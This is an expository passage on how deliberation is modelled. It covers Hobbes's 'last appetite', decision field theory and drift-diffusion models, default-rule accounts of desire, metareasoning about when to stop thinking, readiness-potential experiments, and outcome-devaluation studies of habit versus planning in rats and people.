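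Hobbes may have meant only the whole series by "sum". But later in the chapter he compares amounts, saying that a chain of consequences seems good if a man sees more good in it than evil, and one chapter earlier he had defined reasoning as adding and subtracting. If the act is to follow the balance of all the appetites, the earlier ones must affect the last one, and he never explains how they could. Psychologists have since built models in which earlier appetites can affect the last one.

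### Decision field theory

*Decision Field Theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993) models how people choose when they are unsure what will follow. It grew out of older work on approach and avoidance, such as studies of rats that had met both food and electric shocks at the end of a runway. In the model, a person's attention moves from one possible consequence to another, and each consequence pulls the person towards or away from an option while they attend to it. These pulls accumulate, and the person chooses an option when its running total reaches a threshold.

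Busemeyer and Diederich (2002), in *Survey of decision field theory*, write the model as two equations:

P(t + h) = S·P(t) + V(t + h)

V(t) = C·M·W(t)

P(t) lists the strength of preference for each option at time t, and h is a small time step. M is a table of subjective values. For an employee choosing a health plan, it holds the value of each plan's cost and quality under each way the year might turn out. W(t) holds the weight of each of these considerations at time t. The weights fluctuate as attention shifts, and the average of each weight reflects how important the consideration is and how likely its circumstances are. C compares each option with the average of its rivals, so V(t) is the momentary advantage or disadvantage of each option. The matrix S determines how much of the previous preference carries over to the next moment and how strongly the options suppress one another.

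With two options, whatever favours one counts equally against the other, so a single number P is enough. It is positive when the agent leans one way and negative when he leans the other:

P(t + h) = (1 − s·h)·P(t) + V(t + h)

Here s is the rate at which earlier pulls fade.

Suppose the man on the pier can jump or go back to his towel. Jumping is worth 5 to him in enjoyment and 2 in comfort, and the towel is worth 2 in enjoyment and 4 in comfort. The pull is 5 − 2 = +3, towards jumping, when he thinks of enjoyment, and 2 − 4 = −2, towards the towel, when he thinks of comfort. Each thought takes one unit of time, a fifth of P fades with each thought (s = 0.2), and he acts when P reaches 6.5 or −6.5.

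| Thought | Left over from before | New pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim | 0 | +3 | 3.0 |
| Swim | 2.4 | +3 | 5.4 |
| Cold | 4.3 | −2 | 2.3 |
| Swim | 1.9 | +3 | 4.9 |
| Swim | 3.9 | +3 | 6.9 |

He jumps at the fifth thought. As Hobbes held, the appetite that immediately precedes the jump is the last one. But it is no stronger than the first, which did not make him jump. It makes him jump only because it adds to the 3.9 left over from the earlier thoughts.

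The rate s also makes the ambiguity in Hobbes precise. P is the sum of all the pulls if s is 0, because none of them fade, and only the latest pull if s is 1, with one thought per unit of time. Most versions of the model set s between these values, so recent pulls count for more than older ones. Busemeyer and Townsend also allow s to be negative, which makes early pulls grow with time and count for more than later ones.

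The order of his thoughts can then decide what he does. Suppose a friend counts to five, and at five the man must do whatever he leans towards. He thinks of the swim twice and of the cold three times. Without fading, the sum is 6 − 6 = 0, which gives him no reason to go either way. With s = 0.2, he ends at −2.1 if the thoughts of the swim came first, and goes back to his towel. If the thoughts of the cold came first, he ends at 2.3 and jumps. When he stops at a threshold, order matters even without fading, because he may act before an important thought has come up. In the table's example, he would have jumped without considering the cold if he had thought of the swim three times in a row.

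The threshold has no counterpart in Hobbes. Busemeyer and Townsend (1992), in *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory*, describe it as an inhibition that prevents movement until preference overcomes it. They treat it as constant over short deliberations but allow that it may weaken as the drawbacks of waiting grow. For Hobbes, an appetite is already the start of a movement, so only an aversion could hold it back. This inhibition isn't an aversion to either option, since it holds both back equally. A follower of Hobbes could call it an aversion to acting hastily, but it would be an unusual one, because it concerns how the man decides rather than the water.

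### The drift-diffusion model

Decision field theory is one of a family of sequential sampling models, in which a decision rests on repeated samples of noisy information. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) trace modern theories of response time to this idea. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the mathematics in the 1940s for inspecting batches of goods. The best-known psychological version is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 to explain how quickly people recognise words they have studied. In this model, a running total moves towards the better-supported answer at an average rate δ, while random noise with variance φ² per unit of time makes it fluctuate. The person answers when the total reaches θ or −θ.

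In the drift-diffusion model the drift is the same wherever the total happens to be. In decision field theory it is δ − s·P, so it depends on the preference already formed. Setting s to 0 turns the two-option theory into a simple drift-diffusion model, for which the chance of choosing the better option is

1 / (1 + e^(−2δθ/φ²))

The logarithm of the odds is therefore proportional to the threshold. In an example from Busemeyer and Diederich, raising the threshold from 1 to 2.5 increases the chance of choosing the better of two options from 58% to 69%, and the average decision time from about 1.0 to 5.9 units. A cautious person, or anyone facing an important decision, can choose more reliably by setting a higher threshold, but will take much longer to decide.

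The static model of choice is a limiting case of Busemeyer and Townsend's theory. They show that if the noise shrinks to zero and the total settles immediately on the difference between the options' expected utilities, the agent always picks the option with the higher expected utility. A preference ordering is therefore enough to predict the choices of an agent who deliberates instantly and without wavering.

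The theory also handles Buridan's ass, which must choose between two equally good bales. Here δ is 0, but the noise still carries the total to one of the thresholds, after θ²/φ² units of time on average. The ass therefore eats one of the bales without having a reason to prefer it.

### Evidence from choices, times and eye movements

When people choose repeatedly between the same two options, they usually take less time over the one they choose more often, as Petrusic and Jamieson reported in 1978. A simple drift-diffusion process that starts midway between its thresholds can't explain this, because it reaches both equally fast on average. Busemeyer and Diederich explain it by the order in which people attend to different considerations. People begin with the most important one, such as the cost of a health plan, and usually decide quickly on that basis. When they don't, they turn to quality,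 which may favour the other plan, so the less popular choices take longer. In the model, the difference disappears if attention never moves or if it moves so fast that the considerations act as one.

The same mechanism predicts that a tight deadline can reverse a preference. If one plan costs slightly less but the other is of much higher quality, someone in a hurry decides on cost alone, while someone with more time goes on to consider quality and switches to the second plan. Experimenters have found such reversals, which a fixed ranking of the two plans doesn't predict.

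Other evidence comes from adding options. In Busemeyer and Diederich's example, option A scores 5 and 1 on two considerations, option C scores 1 and 5, and the person gives 60% of his attention to the consideration on which A does well. When A and C are the only options, A beats C. If B, a near copy of A, is added and the threshold is low, C becomes the favourite, at 40% against 31% for A and 29% for B. Attention to the consideration on which A does well favours both A and B, so they split the choices made at those times. With a high threshold, the model predicts that A leads again, at 37%. These percentages are calculated from the model, but people do violate the rule that adding an option shouldn't reverse the order of two others. Amos Tversky had documented such violations by 1972.

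Adding an option that is similar to A but clearly worse can raise the share of people who choose A. Many standard models rule this out, including Tversky's own elimination by aspects, in which a person discards options that lack some desired feature. *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend, 2001) extends decision field theory to several options by treating it as a network in which similar options suppress each other. The worse option acquires a negative preference, which turns its suppression of other options into a boost. Most of that boost goes to A because A is similar to it.

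The theory implies that someone who chooses A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, will choose A over C more than half the time. Busemeyer and Diederich acknowledge occasional reports of people who don't, and their theory can't explain these choices.

The most direct evidence on whether people choose by the sum of their appetites or by the last one comes from eye movements. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) tracked the gaze of 39 people as they chose between pairs of snacks. Participants tended to choose the snack they looked at last, unless it was much the worse of the two. A running total can explain this pattern, which resembles Hobbes's last appetite, if the value of the snack a person isn't looking at counts for only about 30% of its usual amount. The total then moves towards whichever snack the person is looking at, so it usually crosses the threshold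 while they are looking at the one they choose. Gaze might instead follow a preference that has already formed, but Armel, Beaumel and Rangel (2008) found that showing one food for longer than another made people more likely to choose it if the foods were attractive, and less likely if they were unpleasant.

How much the order of information matters seems to vary. Ashby and Rakow, in *Forgetting the past*, studied how people value gambles after watching a series of outcomes. Earlier research had found that recent outcomes had more influence than older ones. But Mantonakis and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who taste several samples of wine, all secretly from one bottle, tend to prefer the first. In his doctoral thesis, Bhui found that order effects in choice closely followed order effects in memory, and that tiring or distracting people weakened the advantage of what came first.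 So s is probably not a constant of human nature. *Finding the right fit* compares several ways of building such models, one of which has a free parameter for the weight of accumulated value relative to new input.

Neuroscientists have looked for the running total in the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Drift Diffusion Model* describes experiments in which an animal watches a cloud of moving dots and moves its eyes to show which way they drift. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, which helps to control eye movements, increased their firing at a speed that depended on how many dots moved together. Their firing reached the same level just before each decision, as accumulation to a threshold predicts. But a gradual rise in the average can hide sudden jumps that happen at different moments on different trials. Latimer and colleagues (2015) argued that jumps described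 most of the neurons they examined better than ramps did, though other researchers dispute this. Katz and colleagues (2016) then silenced the area in monkeys and found that the animals judged motion about as well as before, so the activity there may follow a decision made elsewhere in the brain.

If the jumps are real, they would fit Bramhall's view that a compass needle's coming to rest is different from its swinging. The ramps would fit Hobbes's view better, because deciding would then be only the point at which a gradual process has gone far enough.

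Several rival models fit the choices and times about as well. The leaky competing accumulator of Marius Usher and James McClelland has separate totals that fade and inhibit one another. It explains some effects of adding options by assuming that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains. In the linear ballistic accumulator of Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote, each total climbs in a straight line without moment-to-moment noise, and only its starting point and speed vary randomly from one occasion to the next. Donkin and colleagues compared this model with the diffusion model in 2011 and drew mostly the same conclusions about people from both. The fits are therefore much stronger evidence for some race towards a threshold than for wavering between foreseen goods and harms. The eye-movement experiments are better evidence for wavering, but they record only what a person looked at, so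 what he thought about has to be inferred.

### Resolving conflicting desires by rule

One can also model deliberation without quantities. Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, treats both beliefs and desires as default rules. A default rule lets an agent draw a conclusion unless it contradicts the agent's other conclusions. If a man believes that rain will make him wet, he has a rule from "it rains" to "I get wet". If he would rather stay dry even in the rain, he has another rule, marked as a desire, from "it rains" to "I don't get wet". Applying the rules as far as possible without contradiction produces a set of conclusions that Thomason calls an extension. When rules conflict, there may be several extensions, depending on which rule the agent sets aside.

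Beliefs must take priority over desires, or the agent will engage in wishful thinking. A hiker who believes that it will rain and that rain will soak him has to conclude that he will get wet, however much he dislikes it. But this priority doesn't prevent all wishful thinking. Suppose someone would like decaffeinated coffee, believes he can have it only if the café stocks it, and has no opinion about whether it does. The rules still allow him to conclude that he will have his coffee, and therefore that the café stocks it.

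Thomason's remedy is to add planning. The agent combines its beliefs and desires with a sequence of actions. It keeps the combination only if the beliefs and actions together imply everything in it, including that the desires are satisfied, so an outcome can no longer enter a plan merely because the agent wants it.

The hiker is getting wet and would like to change into dry clothes, which are at home, but he would also like to avoid the two-hour walk back. The logic allows two kinds of plan, walking home to change or hiking on and staying wet, and leaves the choice between them open. Thomason suggests using numerical utilities to compare the drawbacks in such cases, though he doubts that the usual methods would settle this one, since they work best on decisions that recur in much the same form.

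Thomason's rules don't add desires together. A desire that is overridden contributes nothing, and because the rules have no strengths, ten small desires can't outweigh a large one. This is a serious gap in an account of weighing. Accumulator models have the opposite gap, since they start from a list of options with no account of where it came from. An agent could use rules like Thomason's to discard what it can't achieve and then weigh what remains.

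Hobbes took it as obvious that nobody deliberates about what can no longer be changed. Thomason also tries to secure this principle, but finds a loophole. Suppose a robot can move block A only if block B isn't on top of it. Then "the robot moves A" implies "B wasn't on A". A robot that wishes B were not on A at the start could plan to move A and count its wish as satisfied by the plan. The inference is sound, but moving A doesn't cause B to have been elsewhere. Thomason thinks a proper solution would have to represent causes explicitly.

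### When to stop thinking

Agent models need an explicit rule for when to stop deliberating, which Hobbes does not give. Nothing in his account makes an agent deliberate longer about buying a house than about buying lunch.

Sometimes an outside deadline ends deliberation, as when an employee has an appointment to sign up for a health plan. The agent then chooses whichever option it prefers at that moment. How much a later appointment would help depends on how long the effects of earlier thoughts last. Suppose the average pull toward the better option in one unit of time is half the size of the typical random fluctuation. If past pulls don't fade, the agent will favour the better option 84% of the time after 4 units and 98% of the time after 16. If they fade at a rate of s = 0.5, then by Busemeyer and Townsend's formula the agent will never favour the better option more than 84% of the time,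 however long it deliberates.

An agent with a fixed threshold stops deliberating when the evidence reaches it, however long that takes. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for choosing between two hypotheses of known difficulty, this kind of rule needs the fewest samples on average for a given error rate. Usually people don't know in advance how far apart their options are, and Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki showed in 2018 that the threshold should then fall with time. If someone has thought for an hour about two holidays and still has no clear preference, the holidays are probably about equally good, and more thought isn't worth much. In Bhui's experiments on perceptual decisions, people departed significantly from the best policy when he varied difficulty and pay, although a newer model based on optimality fitted their behaviour better than its predecessor.

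Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed in the 1950s that people often stop searching at the first option they find that is good enough. He called this satisficing. Unlike in a race between options, the agent judges each option against a standard and never has to compare two. An agent that considers things one at a time, as Hobbes thought men and beasts do, could follow this rule.

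Taking the first option that is good enough can even be the best policy, if the standard is set correctly. Suppose flats in a city are worth anything from 0 to 10 to a tenant, with all values equally likely, and each viewing costs her 0.2. If she already has a flat worth r, the expected improvement from one more viewing is (10 − r)²/20, which equals 0.2 when r is 8. She should therefore take the first flat worth 8 or more, which takes five viewings on average to find. Simon doubted that people could usually do such calculations. He thought instead that their standards rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not.

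The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald generalised the calculation in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat thinking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. Thinking benefits the agent only by changing what it goes on to do. The value of a computation is therefore the expected utility of the action the agent would choose after it, minus the expected utility of the action the agent would choose now, minus the utility lost to the time it takes.

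The hiker in the rain values hiking on at 10 and walking home at 8, so if he had to act now he would hike on. He could first study his map for a short cut home. He thinks there is a 25% chance of finding one, which would make walking home worth 14. If he finds none, he will know he would have to take the long way, and will value walking home at 6. (These fit his present estimate, since 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 6 = 8.) Finding a short cut would change his decision and gain him 4, while finding none would gain him nothing, so the expected benefit of looking is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If the discomfort of standing still with the map is 0.4, looking has a net value of 0.6 and he should do it. If the discomfort is 1.5, it outweighs the benefit and he should hike on.

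Now suppose the map could only refine his estimate for walking home from 8 to either 7 or 9. He would learn something about his options but hike on either way, so the map would not be worth the discomfort. An agent using a threshold on preference would keep deliberating as long as its preference was weak. Russell and Wefald's rule differs most from a threshold in cases like this, because the agent continues only while further thought might reverse its preference and is worth the trouble.

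Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so an agent that always did this first would never begin. Russell and Wefald's programs avoid the regress by approximating. They estimate the value of each computational step as if the agent would act immediately afterwards, and take the best step if its value is positive. This can make an agent stop deliberating too soon. If a hiker's short cut needs both a path on the map and an open bridge, checking either one alone might never change the hiker's mind, although checking both would.

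Hobbes could explain some of this by treating the discomfort of standing in the rain as an aversion that may become strong enough to end the deliberation. But it is an aversion to deliberating, and it counts equally against both paths, so the hiker could be sure he wanted to stop thinking and still not know which way to walk. An account of deciding needs to explain both what ends the weighing and what determines its result, and in these models the two are separate.

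### Brain activity before choices that matter

In the 1960s, researchers found that a slow electrical change over the top of the head, which they named the readiness potential, begins about a second or more before a person makes a spontaneous movement. In 1983, Benjamin Libet reported an experiment in which people simply flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. The potential started some hundreds of milliseconds before they said they became aware of deciding to move. Many have taken this to mean that the brain decides before the person does, but Libet's participants had nothing to deliberate about.

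In 2012, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene used an accumulator model to propose a different explanation. When someone has no reason to move at one moment rather than another, random fluctuations in brain activity eventually carry a total over a threshold, triggering the movement. If researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average them, the fluctuations that happened to be rising look like a steady build-up, so on this view the start of the readiness potential isn't a decision.

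Maoz, Yaffe, Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested whether the readiness potential also precedes choices that people make for reasons. They showed about twenty participants pairs of charity names and asked them to press a key to choose one from each pair. In deliberate trials, the chosen charity stood to receive $1,000, and the researchers honoured one of the choices at the end. In arbitrary trials, each charity stood to receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. Participants took longer over the deliberate choices, which also matched their earlier ratings of the charities much more closely. The readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices, as expected, but was absent or too small to detect before deliberate ones.

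The team then built a drift-diffusion model with two components. In the model, noise mostly determines arbitrary choices, as it does for Buridan's ass, while the difference in value mostly determines deliberate ones. The team assigned the value component to a different brain region from the one that generates the readiness potential. The model reproduces the recordings, but the team didn't observe this second region.

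The result is a good reason not to extend Libet's conclusion from finger movements to decisions about jobs or donations, but it is weaker evidence about what does precede such decisions. Scalp electrodes pick up only some brain activity, and averaging removes activity whose timing varies between trials. The longer thinking time in deliberate trials could also have blurred a signal, although the team checked for this and found it didn't explain the difference. Another signal, which reflects preparation to move one hand rather than the other, appeared in both kinds of trial.

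The experiment also can't show whether a decision is a separate state from the last appetite, because participants pressed the key as soon as they had made up their minds. Finding a state that lasts after the weighing ends would require making people wait between deciding and acting.

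## Checking that a choice rests on foreseen outcomes and not on habit

For Hobbes, the appetites and aversions in deliberation come from foreseen goods and harms. The threshold models need only a pull towards each option, which may come from imagining what the option will bring or from how rewarding it has been in the past. Suppose a commuter buys coffee at the same kiosk every morning. His choice is goal-directed if it depends on what he expects the coffee to be like and how much he wants that now. It is a habit if the sight of the kiosk sets off the routine, which would then continue for a while even if he stopped liking coffee. Watching him on ordinary mornings won't show which it is, because he buys the coffee either way.

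### Spoiling the reward

Early psychologists disagreed about whether animals act on foreseen outcomes or on habit. Edward Thorndike held that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, without the animal learning that the response leads to the reward. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what their actions lead to. As Drummond and Niv (2024) explain, Tolman's theory implies that a rat that presses a lever for food will press less if it stops wanting the food or if pressing no longer produces it. On Thorndike's theory, the response should continue until new experience weakens it.

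The standard test is outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by following the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the rat is returned to the lever and the experimenter counts its presses without delivering any food. If food were delivered, the rat could learn by pressing that the lever now produced unpleasant food, and even an animal acting only from habit, as Thorndike described, would slow down.

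A rat might also press less because it felt unwell. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this by using two foods. The rats earned one by pressing and received the other free. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and a control group to the free food. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group, both when the two foods came on separate days and, in another experiment, when they alternated within each session. Later tests confirmed that the control group's aversion was about as strong. So the difference in pressing depended on which food the lever had produced, as Tolman's theory predicts.

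### How training changes the result

Christopher Adams then varied the amount of training. In experiments published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed the lever less after he devalued the food, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their controls. The heavily trained rats still worked for food they disliked, as Thorndike's theory predicts.

Later experimenters found exceptions, which Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) collected in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. Rats that learn two actions for two foods, such as pressing a lever for one and pulling a chain for the other, remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Putting the head into the food tray, the last action before eating, also seems to remain sensitive, though the evidence for this is weaker. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral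 striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive however long they train, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, are insensitive even after moderate training. This suggests that rats have two systems for choosing actions, each of which can work without the other.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when a rat no longer experiences the connection between pressing and food, and that the amount of training doesn't matter in itself. A rat that presses at a high, steady rate never finds out what happens when it presses less. This would also explain why having two actions protects against habit, since a rat stops pressing the lever while it pulls the chain. Some schedules weaken the connection from the start. If food becomes available only after a wait, pressing twice as fast earns hardly any more of it, and rats form habits more readily.

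Recent results also suggest that the amount of training is a poor guide to whether an action is habitual. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, even after at least 100 sessions, 44 rats still pressed less for alcohol when they had just drunk some. But *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats became insensitive to devaluation within six sessions when the lever's appearance marked the start of each trial. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports a clear devaluation effect after 16 sessions but none after two or eight, as if the rats had begun with something like a habit and learned about the outcome later.

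### A planner and a learner that prefer the same lever

Daw and colleagues describe both systems in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from reward. One system is a planner, or "model-based" agent. It has a model of the world consisting of the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and the reward R(s) in each final situation. It calculates the value Q of an action by looking ahead:

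Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum covers every situation that might come next, and "max" selects the best action there. In a final situation, the value is R(s).

The other system is a "model-free" learner. It has no model, only a stored number for each action. After each attempt it moves that number part of the way towards the reward it received:

new Q = old Q + α · (reward − old Q)

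Here α is the learning rate. If the reward comes only after several actions, the learner uses the stored value of the next action in place of the reward. Value therefore spreads back from the food to earlier actions a little at a time.

Suppose a rat can press a left lever, which yields a pellet on 80% of presses, or a right lever, which yields sugar water on 90%. A pellet is worth 1 to the rat and sugar water 0.6. A planner values the left lever at 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the right at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A learner with learning rate α = 0.1 starts with both values at zero. Its first pellet raises the left lever's value to 0.1 and its second to 0.19. After many presses of both levers, its stored values settle around 0.8 and 0.54, so it prefers the left lever, as the planner does.

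The experimenter then pairs pellets with nausea, away from the levers, so that a pellet is worth −1. (The simulations in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* use the same figure.)

| Agent | Left lever before | Left lever after | Right lever | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.54 | Right |
| Learner | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 | Left |

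When the planner changes the reward for a pellet in its model, its preference reverses. The value the learner has stored for pressing contains no information about pellets, so it stays the same until the rat presses again.

The example also shows why the details of the test matter. If the left lever still delivered pellets, two of them would lower the learner's value for it from 0.8 to 0.62 and then to 0.46, and the learner would switch to the right lever too. Withholding food only slows this decline, since each unrewarded press removes a tenth of the current value, leaving 0.52 after four presses. Experimenters therefore keep the test short. They also compare the rats with others whose food they haven't spoiled, because both groups press less when no food arrives.

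Daw and colleagues explain why an animal might need both systems. A planner makes better use of limited experience, because anything it learns about one step immediately affects its estimates for every earlier step. But each step of looking ahead takes effort and introduces errors. A learner needs more experience, but can then recall a value without calculating anything. In their model, the animal uses whichever system is less uncertain about the action. In simulations, the learner came to control the lever press after long training, while the planner kept control of the final move to the food tray, which requires less looking ahead. When there were two actions and two foods, the animal had less experience with each, and the planner kept control of the lever press too. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce this pattern and did not attempt a close numerical fit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off*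 uses a different rule, which compares the benefit of planning with the time it takes, much as Russell and Wefald's programs determine whether to continue computing.

On either account, a habit can serve the same ends as planning, but it is still awkward for Hobbes. The learner is drawn to the left lever and averse to nothing, so it seems to have an appetite for pressing, yet no foreseen good produces that appetite. Hobbes could call the press voluntary, as he did a sudden blow struck in anger, but he couldn't say it came from deliberation.

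Even the planner's foresight may depend on recent experience. For some actions, a rat presses less only if it has tasted the food in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the rat must taste the food to learn how little it now wants it. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting makes the planner's estimates more certain, so the planner controls the action instead of the habit system. If they are right, rats whose habit system has been disabled should press less even without tasting the devalued food.

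### The two-step task

An experimenter can spoil a particular food only once, so outcome devaluation yields little data about each person. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published an alternative, the two-step task, which gives some evidence of planning on every trial. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017) describes the task as having three states in two stages, with two actions in each state. A person first chooses between pictures A and B. A leads to picture pair X 70% of the time and pair Y 30% of the time, and B has the opposite odds. The person then chooses a picture from that pair and either wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning drift slowly during the game.

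Trials with an unlikely transition distinguish planning from habit. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on Y, and wins. A learner that credits the win to its first choice will tend to choose A again. A planner instead raises its estimate of Y, which B is more likely to reach. If both pairs were worth 0.5 beforehand and the win raises Y to 0.6, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.57, so the planner switches to B. Most people's choices fall between these patterns, so researchers usually fit a weighted average of the two sets of values and treat the planner's weight as a measure of how much the person plans.

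That weight is hard to interpret. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed in 2020 that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of how the game works can make choices that look like a mixture of planning and habit. When they explained the game more fully, people chose almost entirely like planners. Thomas Akam and colleagues pointed out the opposite problem in 2015. A player who has noticed which pair is currently paying well can learn a rule for what to choose at such times, and will then switch as a planner would, but without looking ahead.

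The model-free part of the score is also a poor measure of habit. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, discuss three studies in which people with higher planning scores coped better with outcome devaluation, while model-free scores were unrelated to performance. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports an exploratory analysis in which model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour. This makes sense because a model-free player in the two-step task may change his choice after a single win or loss, whereas a habit should be slow to change.

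### Rats at the fork

The devaluation experiments support part of Hobbes's claim that beasts deliberate as men do. They show that a rat's action can depend on an outcome it expects, but they don't show that it considers one outcome and then another before acting.

At a fork in a maze, rats often stop and turn their heads one way and then the other, as if wavering. Psychologists in the 1930s called this vicarious trial and error. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats at such forks. Place cells in the hippocampus each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot, so researchers can estimate a rat's position from which cells are active. When the rats paused, the estimated position moved ahead of them, down one arm of the maze and then the other. These recordings look much like the thought of where to go that Hobbes said comes before every step.

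A sceptic can accept the recordings and still doubt that the rats were deliberating, because place cells represent positions along a path, while deliberation also requires the animal to expect something at the end of it and to want or fear it. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* describes 25 groups of cells from six rats that ran along four routes, two of which led to the same goal. The cells' activity in the start box and on the shared stem of the maze indicated which route the rat was about to take. But the patterns for the two routes with a common goal were no more likely to match than expected by chance.

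Other recordings also leave open whether the rat foresaw an outcome or followed a habit, because a rat's brain might represent a habitual route in advance too. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, activity in both regions predicted a rat's turn while the rat was still on the shared stem. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, about 64% of the cells active in the start box represented the rat's paths out to the food.

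Johnson and Redish's result is harder to dismiss in this way, because the activity represented paths down both arms and the rat could take only one. But the activity might still accompany a choice that another part of the brain was making. A better experiment would teach the rat, away from the maze, to dislike the food at the end of one arm, then record its brain activity and its choice when it next paused at the fork. If activity representing that arm made the rat turn the other way, before it had tried the arm again, that would be good evidence that it was weighing what it foresaw. Until then, lever presses are the stronger evidence that animals foresee outcomes, and the recordings suggest that they consider those outcomes one at a time.

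### The difficulty of producing habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, for either one day or three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack but the three-day group did not, which suggests that the longer training had made pressing a habit.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. In the first two, people pressed pedals to avoid mild shocks or unpleasant noises, and the experimenters then disconnected an electrode or removed an earpiece, so one of the responses no longer served a purpose. In the third, people earned fictitious coins, some of which later lost their value. The last two experiments closely followed Tricomi's.

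| Task | People | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

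None of the experiments showed that more training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In the shock task, responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 for the other signal, and the fall did not differ reliably between the groups. The coin and snack experiments gave moderate evidence that training made no difference, with Bayes factors of about 4. The evidence from the avoidance tasks was inconclusive. De Wit and colleagues caution that longer training might still have reduced sensitivity, and mention a diary study in which new everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form.

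Two teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to replicate Tricomi's result. Most people in both groups kept pressing for the devalued snack, however, and the teams suggested that the task might create habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation. Someone who is full may still want to win crisps to eat later, in which case the snack has not lost its value and he is still pursuing a goal. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of snacks, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Training again made no difference, but now most people stopped responding for the devalued outcome. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood that it had lost its value. Similarly, in the two earlier teams' data, the people whose appetite for the snack had fallen least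 looked the most habitual. This is a serious problem for any experiment that infers a habit only from continued responding.

Training has a measurable effect when people have little time to think. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that heavily trained people who had to switch between two sets of responses favoured the more practised set when they answered within about a second. The effect had mostly disappeared when they took 2.5 to 3 seconds. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, training made people slower to break a learned response under time pressure. *A novel free-operant framework* had people train in a mobile game during their daily lives, and also found that longer training produced habits. But the more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had trained more.

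People may form habits as rats do and override them when they have time, but the measures of habit don't yet agree well enough to be sure. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports that time pressure had different effects depending on whether people had to adjust to devalued outcomes or learn new responses to old signals. It also cites a study in which two measures of habit, taken from the same people, were uncorrelated. The other standard test, in which responding now prevents the reward, also failed to detect habits in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025).

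### Foresight without commitment

When an agent stops acting as soon as the outcome loses its value, that is good evidence of foresight, but not of an intention. Suppose the woman who booked a dental appointment for Thursday learns on Wednesday that her tooth is sound, and stays at home. Her plan to go evidently depended on what she expected from it, but she would also have stayed at home if she had never formed an intention and had worked out each morning what was best. The planner with the two levers likewise passes the test, even though it keeps no record of having chosen the left one.

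A committed agent may fail the outcome devaluation test. A man resolves to run every morning until the end of the month without reconsidering. After two weeks he no longer enjoys running or cares about getting fit, but he keeps going because he has decided to. His running looks like a habit by that test, although he may have to remind himself of his decision every morning.

Decisions made in advance can also improve people's scores. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes an experiment by Verhoeven and colleagues in which some people planned what to press when they saw a particular picture, and others planned only which outcome to avoid. Those who had planned a specific response made fewer slips after devaluation. The difference lay in what they had decided beforehand, but an observer who saw only the scores might attribute it to greater foresight. To isolate commitment,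 an experimenter would have to hold the outcomes constant and vary whether the agent had already decided.

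## Modelling what a deliberating agent believes about its own choice

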